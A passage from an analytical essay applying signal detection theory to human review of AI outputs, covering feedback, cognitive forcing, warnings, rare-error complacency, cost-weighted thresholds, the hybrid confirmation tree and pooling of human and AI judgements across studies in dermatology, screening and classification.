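A bigger problem is that none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. The comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. That makes a few alternative explanations less likely, but Berger's team still calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

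Feedback and explanations together are evidently not always enough to raise sensitivity. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after every review whether they were right, and many also saw explanations, but the explanations made almost no difference to accuracy.

One experiment that did vary feedback used an alarm system instead of a modern AI. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students inspect simulated products and decide whether each one was faulty. Working alone, the students had a d' of about 1.8. Half then worked with a system that was better than they were (d' of 2.6, 90% correct), and the other half with a worse one (d' of 1.05, 70% correct). In each group, half the students were told after every decision whether they had been right.

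| | No feedback | Feedback | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the better system | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Students with the worse system | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

These d' values measure how well the students and the system together spotted faulty products. They can rise even if the students get no better at spotting the system's mistakes, and that seems to be what happened. Feedback made students follow both the system's alarms and its all-clear signals more often. With the better system, their accuracy rose from roughly 84% to 89%, just below the system's own 90%. They would have made the same gain by copying the system's answer at random in about 90% of disagreements, instead of 30%.

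The results with the worse system fit this reading. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, students who used this system well could have reached a d' of about 1.9, if its errors were independent of theirs. They could therefore have gained from knowing when to follow it, but feedback didn't help them learn this. Wiczorek and Meyer argue instead that students should have ignored the system because it was less accurate than they were.

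All the students had practised with feedback beforehand, including 80 trials with the system. The experiment therefore compares people who kept getting feedback with people who stopped getting it, and may understate the effect of feedback on people who have never had any.

Learning from feedback also requires feedback on a representative sample of cases. Dermatologists mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious. If the software calls a melanoma harmless and the dermatologist agrees, nobody takes a biopsy, and the error may go unnoticed for months. The dermatologist will therefore hear about the software's false alarms far more often than about the cancers it missed, and could easily learn to distrust the label "malignant", which is the more dangerous one to reject.

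### Making people answer or pause first

Designers can also slow people down by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own, delaying it, or showing it only on request. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think about the case instead of going along with the AI.

In a 2021 paper cited by Berger and colleagues in *Beyond AI advice*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, meaning that people accept fewer wrong outputs. To tell whether sensitivity rose, we also need to know whether people reject more correct outputs. Removing the "clinically validated" seal from the clinic's software would also reduce over-reliance, with the dermatologists accepting 31% of errors instead of 50%. But they would also reject more correct diagnoses, so their d' would stay the same and their accuracy would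 fall from 77% to 69%.

Either result is plausible. Someone who examines a mole before seeing the software's label may notice things the label would have led them to overlook, which would raise their sensitivity. But someone who has committed to an answer may want to defend it, which would make them more reluctant to accept any correction, right or wrong.

The evidence so far points more to reluctance. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people sorted photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion followed the AI less often than people who saw it straight away. Their acceptance rate was closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but they were worse at choosing which suggestions to follow, and their final answers were less accurate. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest experiment, described earlier,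 also points more to reluctance.

Both experiments tested only one form of cognitive forcing. A compulsory pause could give people time to look without committing them to an answer they might then defend, but it would raise sensitivity only if there was useful evidence to find. With thirty more seconds, someone might spot a wrong total on an invoice but probably couldn't tell who wrote a hotel review.

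### Telling people to be sceptical

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau tested a stronger version of this warning in the image-classification experiments described earlier. Half the participants read that the AI was very good but not perfect, and that they should use its classifications. The other half also read that some of its errors could be obvious to humans and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest. This second group was told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

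The warning had almost no effect. Everyone had classified the same images without advice in an earlier session, so we can count how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their original answer.

| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical instruction | 74.4% | 34.3% | 1.06 | −0.12 |
| Neutral instruction | 74.1% | 34.8% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

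We calculated d' and c from the switching rates. Spontaneous changes of mind probably make both d' values too high, as in the colonoscopy study, but they affect both groups in the same way. The data were at least 25 times as likely if the instruction had no effect as if it had one, both for switches to correct advice and for switches to wrong advice.

In Peters and Scharlau's own analysis, the advice improved people's d' for classifying the images by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group, with overlapping intervals. They conclude in the abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but "no clear effect" is a better description. They ran four experiments, one in a laboratory and one online for each of two kinds of image, and only one of the four showed a benefit.

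The analysis found one reliable difference, which was that the sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice. They may also have suffered slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. If the warning had any effect, it seems to have made people a little more reluctant to take advice in general.

Trust in the AI followed much the same pattern. People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Trust was therefore associated with accepting more advice, whether correct or wrong, as would happen with a lower threshold. A campaign to increase or reduce trust would probably move the threshold without changing sensitivity.

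Warnings might work better if they stay on the screen. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a permanent disclaimer reduced over-reliance on a language model. In another, by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer shown only beforehand didn't change people's attitudes to the model's answers. But as with cognitive forcing, over-reliance could drop just because people become more reluctant to accept any answer.

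### Teaching people where the AI fails

People who receive a general warning learn that some outputs are wrong, but not how to find out which. Training could be more specific. For example, dermatologists who learn that the software makes more errors on blurred photographs can be stricter with those and more lenient with the rest. As in the earlier example with the software's reported confidence, using a separate threshold for each group of cases would raise accuracy.

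There is some evidence that this approach works. A 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues cite in their re-analysis of feedback, is titled *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human-AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Better joint performance doesn't by itself show that people became better at spotting errors. Learning about an AI's weaknesses also teaches people something about its strengths, and they may simply rely on it more when it is usually right. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend similar training, which their experiment didn't test, for people who work with systems much more accurate than they are. The training would teach them to recognise cases that are hard for the system and easy for them.

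The second half of that recommendation matters because the dermatologist may be as unreliable as the software on blurred photographs. If she is, the most useful thing she can do is ask for a sharper one.

Seeing more errors doesn't seem to replace this kind of training. Partway through Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the advice got worse in steps, from 90% correct to 75%, 60% and then 45%, before returning to 90%. The researchers expected this to make people better at rejecting wrong advice. People noticed the decline, and once the advice was very poor they reported less trust and more distrust. But when it recovered, they performed about as well as they had before the decline (a d' of about 2.0 for classifying the images in both periods). They hadn't learned to recognise the AI's mistakes, perhaps because these were generated at random and followed no pattern.

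Real AIs' mistakes often follow patterns, but someone has to discover a pattern before anyone can teach it, and a software update can make the lesson obsolete. If the new version handles blur well, a dermatologist who has learned to distrust the AI's diagnoses of blurred photographs will keep rejecting good ones. Her training also won't prepare her for any new weakness the update introduces.

Teaching people to do the task itself is less fragile in this respect. A dermatologist who gets better at diagnosing moles has more evidence for checking any software, including the next version. AI explanations might also help teach the task. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations designed around people's likely misconceptions can improve those people's own decision-making skills. Such an explanation could raise sensitivity in later cases, even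 if it doesn't help anyone catch an error in the case it explains.

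## What happens to human checking when AI errors are rare?

As an AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they might wrongly overturn. In a two-option task, the neutral reviewer described earlier, with a d' of 1, is right 69% of the time no matter how accurate the AI is. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 outputs.

| AI accuracy | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Final accuracy | d' needed to beat the AI |
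|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 138 | 247 | 69% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 35 | 293 | 69% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 7 | 305 | 69% | 4.7 |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, about nine in ten of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. If only accuracy mattered, the reviewer should accept almost everything. Real reviewers can err by continuing to overrule a system that is nearly always right, or by no longer looking carefully, which lowers d'.

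### Overruling a reliable system

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* uses the German word *verschlimmbessern* (to make something worse by trying to improve it) to describe what can happen when people check highly accurate AI. Its examples include medical diagnosis, baggage screening and matching photographs of faces. The article draws on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about highly reliable decision support.

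In-Mind suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate the AI even after seeing its record, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. The article presents the wish to contribute as the most important reason. That is plausible for someone legally responsible for the decision, but the article cites studies only for the other two reasons.

An experiment on fraud detection shows that it takes little to make people stop deferring to software. Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with software that highlighted important information. They told three groups that the software was 100%, 90% and 80% reliable, respectively, and told a fourth group nothing about its reliability.

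Only the people with the "100%" software consistently followed it. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long. The other groups scored below the software's own reliability, and most measures of how they searched the screen didn't change. People seem to have reacted more to whether the software could be wrong at all than to how often. But with about nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between 80% and 90% reliability. The people who followed the software also looked at only half as many sources of information as before, so they would have had trouble noticing an error if the claim of perfection had been false.

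In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students at a simulated subway checkpoint search X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the aid displayed only "Danger" or "Safe", the students' d' for spotting forbidden items was higher than the aid's own, but this advantage shrank as the aid became more reliable, from about 70% to 41% to 11%.

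Zhou also tested a version with two less certain messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe". Students who saw these messages from the 90% aid had a d' of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56, even though information about confidence ought to help. The less certain messages may have encouraged them to overrule correct outputs. However, each group had only six people, and Zhou dropped one participant for scoring below the aid, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Overruling the aid too often would also produce a score below the aid's, so dropping him could make the problem seem smaller than it is.

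An aid's high reliability isn't enough to show that people should defer to it. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices an aid that was right 85% of the time, and the novices did worse overall with it than without it. The researchers attribute this to the aid being only moderately reliable, and they warn that even a highly reliable aid may not help people who are already as good as it is. The novices might have done better if they had overruled the aid more often.

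### Looking without finding

Automation complacency occurs when people who have watched a system succeed many times check it less carefully and miss errors they could have found.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images, then missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those 5 defects, while people checking after the robot found 3.3.

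The people working with the robot uncovered nearly all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these participants kept up the physical search but paid less attention to what they saw. A manager who tracked only how long reviewers spent on each case would probably miss such a drop in attention.

The second inspection was still useful. If people left the robot's correct marks in place, the pair found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with 91 for the robot alone. The comparison covers only missed defects, so without data on false alarms it can't show whether people's d' had fallen or their threshold had moved.

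Experienced professionals can also overlook evidence they would otherwise use. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* examined 312 AI-assisted reviews of slides containing carcinoma. In 19 of them, the pathologist and the AI were both wrong. These errors came from only six cases, and the AI had low confidence in all six. In four of the six, pathologists found the carcinoma when they reviewed the slides without the AI.

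The low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to overlook things they rarely encounter, could also explain the circuit-board result. People who checked the robot's work went through 240 images with no unmarked defects to find. Much of the research on this effect comes from Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues. In one of their simulated baggage searches, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

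Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers that they found when 50% did. In North American screening, three or four women per 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

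Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three ways rarity could cause misses. People might stop searching sooner, require more evidence before calling something a target, or become less drawn to features that targets have. When the target is an AI's error, requiring more evidence is a change of threshold. Some change is sensible, because an odd-looking output from a very good AI is probably correct. Stopping sooner and being less drawn to the right features are worse, because they reduce the evidence the reviewer has. Telling such a reviewer to be stricter would increase rejections without improving their ability to tell errors from correct outputs.

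Rarity can also lower the threshold for reporting a target. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they received feedback, low prevalence made them more reluctant to report disease. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites work by Levari and colleagues in which people clearly became more willing to call something a target as targets became rarer.

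Reviewers seldom learn whether an AI's output was right, so as real errors become rare, they might react as the volunteers did and start to see errors in borderline outputs. Rarity could then contribute to over-intervention as well as complacency. This is a conjecture, since the volunteers judged lesions, not an AI's answers.

Planted targets can help people find rare ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%, which suggests a gain in sensitivity. An earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

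However, when Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, planting one of them more often mainly helped people find that letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items resembling it but didn't inspect more items overall. A company that plants wrong totals among its AI-read invoices may therefore keep its reviewers alert to wrong totals but not to wrong dates.

### When an accepted error costs more

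So far, accepting an error and rejecting a correct output have counted as equally bad. Suppose software has labelled 1,000 moles harmless, but 50 are malignant. If a dermatologist checking the labels accepts a wrong one, a melanoma goes untreated, whereas rejecting a correct one leads to a needless biopsy.

Signal detection theory deals with this by choosing the threshold that gives the best expected payoff, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains. Let K be the cost of accepting an incorrect label divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. Measured in needless biopsies, and with a as the share of these labels that are correct,

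expected cost per mole = a × (1 − HR) + (1 − a) × FAR × K

The best threshold follows in the same way as the one for accuracy, except that each extra incorrect label the dermatologist rejects now saves K biopsies instead of one. The best β is therefore K(1 − a)/a, and the best criterion is

c* = [ln((1 − a)/a) + ln K] / d'

When K is 1, this is the formula for the highest accuracy. A larger K raises c*, so the dermatologist should reject more labels.

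If a missed melanoma is 19 times as harmful as a needless biopsy and 95% of the labels are correct, β is 19 × 0.05/0.95, or 1, and c* is 0. The neutral threshold, which looked wasteful before, is now the best one. A dermatologist with a d' of 1 would miss about 15 melanomas, instead of the 50 she would miss by accepting every label, and order 293 needless biopsies. Her accuracy would fall from 95% to 69%, but the total harm, counting each needless biopsy as 1, would fall by 38%, from 950 to 586.

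The best threshold and the value of checking both depend heavily on K. The table assumes a d' of 1 and the best threshold in each row. All losses are in needless biopsies per 1,000 moles.

| K | Best c | Melanomas missed | Needless biopsies | Cost with checking | Cost of accepting every label | Cost of biopsying every mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.94 | 49.6 | 0.3 | 49.9 | 50 | 950 |
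| 5 | −1.34 | 39.9 | 32 | 231 | 250 | 950 |
| 19 | 0 | 15.4 | 293 | 586 | 950 | 950 |
| 100 | +1.66 | 0.8 | 833 | 910 | 5,000 | 950 |

Checking helps most when accepting every label and biopsying every mole would be equally bad. If a missed melanoma is K = 100 times as bad as a biopsy, the dermatologist should reject so many labels that she might almost as well biopsy everything. If K is only 5, she should accept most labels, and her checking helps little. K would have to be above about 8.5 for a dermatologist with a fixed neutral threshold to do better than one who accepted every label.

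The harms reverse when the software labels a mole malignant. Accepting a wrong label leads to a needless biopsy, and rejecting a correct one leaves a melanoma untreated, so K is 1/19. If 95% of these labels are correct too, a dermatologist with a d' of 1 should accept almost all of them. A clinic could therefore have her check only the moles labelled harmless.

People may not adjust enough when one kind of mistake is worse than another. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets quickly and accurately. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Telling reviewers that missing an error would be terrible may therefore not fully offset the effect of almost never seeing errors.

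### Whether to keep the reviewer

Some people conclude from results like these that accurate AI should work without a reviewer, which makes sense when errors are rare and do little harm. Suppose software sorts office emails into two folders and is right 95% of the time, and anyone who finds an email in the wrong folder can move it in seconds. A reviewer with a d' of 1 would prevent about one mistake per 10,000 emails with the best threshold, but would add more than 2,500 with a neutral threshold.

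Others conclude that a person must keep checking the AI because some errors are too serious to let through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that failures in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure can threaten lives. A reviewer can be worth having even when most of their rejections are wrong, as the example of the moles labelled harmless shows. In-Mind adds that removing people would rule out performing any better than the AI does alone.

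Accountability is a separate reason to keep a human reviewer. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible, unlike an algorithm. But being responsible for errors doesn't make anyone better at finding them, so a reviewer who is there mainly to take the blame may prevent very little harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

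Choosing between these positions requires knowing how often the AI is wrong on the cases it will actually handle, how serious each kind of mistake is, and what the reviewer's d' and criterion are under normal working conditions. A short test with many errors may overestimate d' if the reviewer's attention fades when errors are rare. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues that average performance can also mislead, because frequent small gains can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

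The reviewer's time also costs money. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), research on human-AI teams doesn't currently discuss how large the gain from teamwork is or what the interaction costs. Checking can take longer than expected. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, radiologists made slower assessments because they double-checked the AI's suggestions on top of their usual work.

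In the example of the moles labelled harmless, suppose a needless biopsy costs €200 in total and a missed melanoma costs 19 times as much.

| Share of labels correct | Dermatologist's d' | Most that checking one mole is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | €73 |
| 95% | 0.5 | €38 |
| 99% | 1 | €1.60 |

If checking a mole costs €50, it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the other two. Either complacency that halves her d' or an improvement in the software is enough to reverse the decision. These figures assume that she always uses the best threshold. If she kept a neutral threshold after the software reached 99%, her checking would nearly double the total cost of mistakes compared with accepting every label, before counting her time.

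Removing a person may also create work for someone else. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three AI programs with the first of the human readers who check chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. All three had higher detection rates than the first readers, but they produced 65 to 147 false positives per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the first readers. The remaining readers would have to deal with those false positives.

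The loss from removing a human check depends on how many of the AI's errors the person would have caught. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates what would happen if an AI ruled out some mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. The AI would have ruled out 223 cancers, but radiologists had missed 82 of those, so the net loss would have been 141 cancers in 85,220 examinations, or 0.17%.

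The mammograms that the AI did not rule out also included 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If radiologists found 30% of these, the net loss would fall to 121 cancers. Having radiologists read those that the AI rules out would then catch one extra cancer for every 600 to 700 mammograms they read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a later diagnosis does, how long the readings take, and how many healthy women would be called back for further tests.

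## Can a team beat both members without anyone detecting errors?

The limits derived so far apply to the accept/reject procedure, but not to every way of combining human and machine judgement. A clinic could have its dermatologist diagnose each mole without seeing the software's label, then combine the two diagnoses by a fixed rule, so that nobody would have to judge whether the software was right.

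### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such rule for yes-or-no tasks. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case and makes the final decision.

Suppose both people have accuracy h, the AI has accuracy a, and all errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is right too:

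team accuracy = h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

With h = 0.70 and a = 0.80, this gives 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%, which is strong synergy. With h = 0.60 and a = 0.90, it gives 79.2%, which is 10.8 percentage points worse than the AI alone.

The formula simplifies to h + h(1 − h)(2a − 1), so the tree beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time. It beats the AI only if

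(h/(1 − h))² > a/(1 − a)

The left side is the square of a person's odds of being right, because the tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If people are right 60% of the time, the tree can beat an AI that is up to 69% accurate. That limit rises to 84% if people are right 70% of the time, and to 94% if they are right 80% of the time.

This is consistent with the proof about uniform acceptance. A second dermatologist who diagnoses 70% of moles correctly will side with the software in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Her d' is therefore 1.05, even though she never sees the software's label. Her skill at diagnosing moles helps separate the software's correct labels from its errors, as error detection does in an accept/reject procedure. If her diagnoses were coin flips, her d' would be zero and the tree's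 accuracy would be halfway between h and a.

The earlier ceiling of 94% still applies, because nobody looks at a mole again when the first dermatologist and the software make the same mistake.

The tiebreaker can also be more accurate than the first person. In the example where the tree failed, the first person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. A tiebreaker who is also right 90% of the time would raise the tree's accuracy from 79.2% to 91.8%, slightly above the 90% that the tiebreaker or the AI would reach alone, and would have to look at only 42% of the cases.

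### How the tree did on recorded decisions

Berger and colleagues first compared the tree with a majority vote of three people, using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. In theory, the tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person, and it needs fewer people. With h = 0.70 and a = 0.80, the tree uses an average of 1.38 people per case. A vote that adds the third person only to break ties uses an average of 2.42 and is right 78.4% of the time.

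The data showed the same pattern. The tree was more accurate than the majority vote in all six datasets, by 2.3 points on rearrest and up to 10.4 points on one set of skin images, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even on rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. Shared errors were part of the reason. People and the AI agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. With the observed correlations included, Berger and colleagues' model predicted that the tree would be more accurate than the vote but less accurate than the AI in every dataset.

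The same group's later paper, by Berger and colleagues, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets described earlier. The tree did better on all ten, with gains of 0.3 points on beer reviews and 6.6 points on hotel reviews, and a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The individual intervals for four of the datasets included zero.

The price is the second person. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 20% of cases for the colonoscopy experts and 49% for the hotel reviews. (One passage of the paper gives the lower end as 22%, the figure for book reviews.)

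How well the tree does against advice depends heavily on the tiebreaker's accuracy. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the tree was 5.6 to 17 points better than advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, depending on the first person's ability. It was 1 to 3.3 points worse when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. Hospitals short of senior doctors could therefore reserve them for the contested cases.

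The tree lost outright in three of the 16 comparisons with explained or otherwise enriched AI advice, all from the hotel reviews. There, a tiebreaker is little better than a coin flip, and the formula predicts only about 70% accuracy for the tree. People who received advice did better by following the AI more often. The largest loss, 6 points, was in the condition that stated the AI's accuracy.

The tree won 11 of the 16 comparisons and roughly tied two others. But three of those wins should be discounted because they came from the hotel-review conditions without a label, where the tree had the AI's answer and people didn't.

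### Is poor discrimination the reason?

Berger and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the tree wins because people can't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough. The body of the paper adds a second reason, that people take too little advice. Their detection model uses the accuracy of the people and the AI, together with the measured d' and c, to predict whether the tree or the advised person will do better. It was right in 37 of 41 comparisons, and the four wrong predictions all involved small or uncertain differences.

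That record is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting a win for the tree would have been right in about 35 of the 41 cases. The model also uses hit and false-alarm rates measured in the same data it is predicting, so the comparison mainly tests whether assuming independent errors makes the predictions much worse.

The rates in disagreement cases allow a more direct test. Tiebreakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer 47% of the time when it was wrong. If we treat the tiebreaker's answer as accepting or rejecting the AI's, we can calculate d' and c as we would for an advised person. The last column uses the earlier averages of 21 disagreements per 100 cases in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong.

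| | HR | FAR | d' | c | Net gain over one person alone, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 | 4.5 |
| Tiebreaker | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 | 8.0 |
| Advised person with the tiebreaker's c | 70% | 54% | 0.43 | −0.31 | 7.7 |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 | n/a | 8.0 |

Tiebreakers were hardly more sensitive than advised people, but they ended up on the AI's side far more often. Moving the advised person's threshold to match, with no change in d', closes about nine-tenths of the gap. On these averages, the tree's advantage lies mostly in readiness to accept.

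Berger and colleagues' explanation isn't wrong, since advised people with a d' of about 1.05 could have matched the tree while staying just as reluctant to change their minds. But people who were no better at spotting errors could have nearly matched it by changing their minds more often. On these averages, the tree only matches the AI.

Tiebreakers never saw the AI's answer, so "readiness" is a poor description of their c, which reflects which mistakes they share with the AI. If errors were independent and people were right 69% of the time, as these averages imply, tiebreakers would have accepted 69% of the AI's right answers and only 31% of its wrong ones. The net gain would have been about 10.5 cases per 100, comfortably more than from following the AI, so the tree would have had strong synergy. In fact, they sided with 53% of the AI's wrong answers, presumably because a photograph that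 misleads the software often misleads the second dermatologist too.

The earlier cautions about pooled rates also apply to this calculation. It gives reason to doubt that discrimination explains most of the tree's lead, but it can't establish whether it does in any one dataset.

### The extra person

The comparison with AI advice is confounded because the tree gets a fresh judgement from a second person in every contested case, while the advised person works alone. Some of the 4.45 points may come from that second person rather than from keeping the judgements independent. A fairer test would give both sides the same amount of human time, for instance by letting two advised people confer or by sending a colleague the cases where an advised person overrules the AI.

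The tree also beat majority votes of up to 15 people working without AI, so extra people can't fully explain its advantage. That comparison shows the value of adding an AI's vote, but not whether an AI helps more by voting than by advising.

Nobody in these studies worked as part of a tree. Berger and colleagues assembled it afterwards from answers that people had given alone, pairing every first person with every possible tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was contested, which might make them more careful. If they could also see which answer was the AI's, they would again be deciding whether to accept advice, which people are usually reluctant to do.

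The extra work is smallest where two people already judge every case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. A clinic that follows them could replace the second reading with the AI's and call in another radiologist only when the AI and the first radiologist disagree.

### Pooling the strength of the evidence

The tree uses only yes-or-no answers. If the person and the AI both report how strong their evidence is, a formula can combine the two reports without a third judgement. For observers whose noise is independent, the best weights are proportional to each one's d', and

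pooled d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

Two observers with a d' of 2.5 are each right 89.4% of the time in an unbiased yes-or-no task. Together they reach a d' of about 3.5 and are right 96.1% of the time.

The weights needn't be exact. A plain average gives a d' of (d'₁ + d'₂)/√2, which is the same as exact weights would give for equal observers and only slightly lower for moderately unequal ones. It beats the better observer as long as the weaker one's d' is more than about 41% of the stronger one's. *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* reports a similar pattern from averaging a neural network's similarity scores for pairs of faces with ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the network and the person grew.

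People who have to combine judgments in their heads fall well short. In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants sorted dot patterns with an aid that was right 93% of the time (d' = 3). The aid raised their d' by 0.54 on average. The table shows how far each of Bartlett and McCarley's seven benchmarks lay above or below the participants' performance with the aid.

| Benchmark | Difference in d' |
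|---|---|
| Pool both strengths, weighted by d' | +1.00 |
| Pool both strengths, weighted equally | +0.92 |
| Use the best threshold after each of the aid's labels | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either member does | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better member | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Follow the aid in a random half of disagreements | −0.27 |

The bottom two rows represent uniform acceptance. People who could see the patterns did about as well as someone who sided with the aid in most disagreements, chosen at random. They probably weren't doing that, because the way their answers shifted with the aid's label didn't match any of the seven rules. One of the three experiments gave only the aid's labels, so its participants couldn't reach the top two benchmarks. In the other two, seeing the strength of the aid's evidence didn't help participants.

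By the pooling formula, a participant with a d' of 2 could have answered correctly about 96% of the time with this aid, but participants were correct only 90% of the time. A simple program that averaged their ratings with the aid's would have closed most of that gap, if their ratings reflected how strong the evidence looked to them.

The shortfall also appears in tasks that don't use coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports highly inefficient teamwork in face matching, and notes similar results in visual search, target detection and numerical estimation. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, however, pairs of human collaborators were substantially more efficient than people working with an aid, even one with a d' of 3.

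The benefit also depends on the aid's reliability. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's discrimination, while one with 60% reliability did not. Even ideal pooling with the 60% aid would raise a d' of 2 only to about 2.06.

### Does pooling stop working above some level of shared error?

Pooling helps less when observers share noise. If two observers each have a d' of 2.5 and their noise has a correlation of 0.5, their pooled d' is 2.9 and their accuracy is 92.6%, compared with 3.5 and 96.1% if their noise were uncorrelated.

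Guo and colleagues, whose 2026 preprint supplied the earlier formula for shared errors, make the stronger claim that no rule for combining answers and confidence can beat both members once the correlation between their errors reaches a certain threshold. For two equally accurate members, they put that threshold at roughly the members' accuracy, so two members who are each right 80% of the time could gain nothing at a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

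The data fit the general idea. Guo and colleagues combined recorded answers from people and image classifiers in 4,000 pairs. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold beat their better member by 4.2 points on average. The other 1,847 pairs gained an average of 0.3 points, which could be chance.

The formula itself is much less reliable. The paper says it is exact only near chance and leaves the full derivations for other cases to an extended version. For two members with accuracy a, it reduces to a²/(1 − a). That gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy, as intended, but 3.2 at 80%, where the paper states 0.8. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the formula rules nothing out above about 62% accuracy. The paper also says near-perfect members need a correlation near zero, but the formula's threshold rises with accuracy.

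The claim also conflicts with the standard model for equally able members, in which pooling helps at any noise correlation below 1, though the gain becomes tiny as the correlation approaches 1. If the members differ in ability, the weaker one's evidence adds nothing when the noise correlation equals the weaker d' divided by the stronger. For a dermatologist with a d' of 1 and software with a d' of 2, that correlation is 0.5. This is the case worked earlier, in which her best policy was to accept every label.
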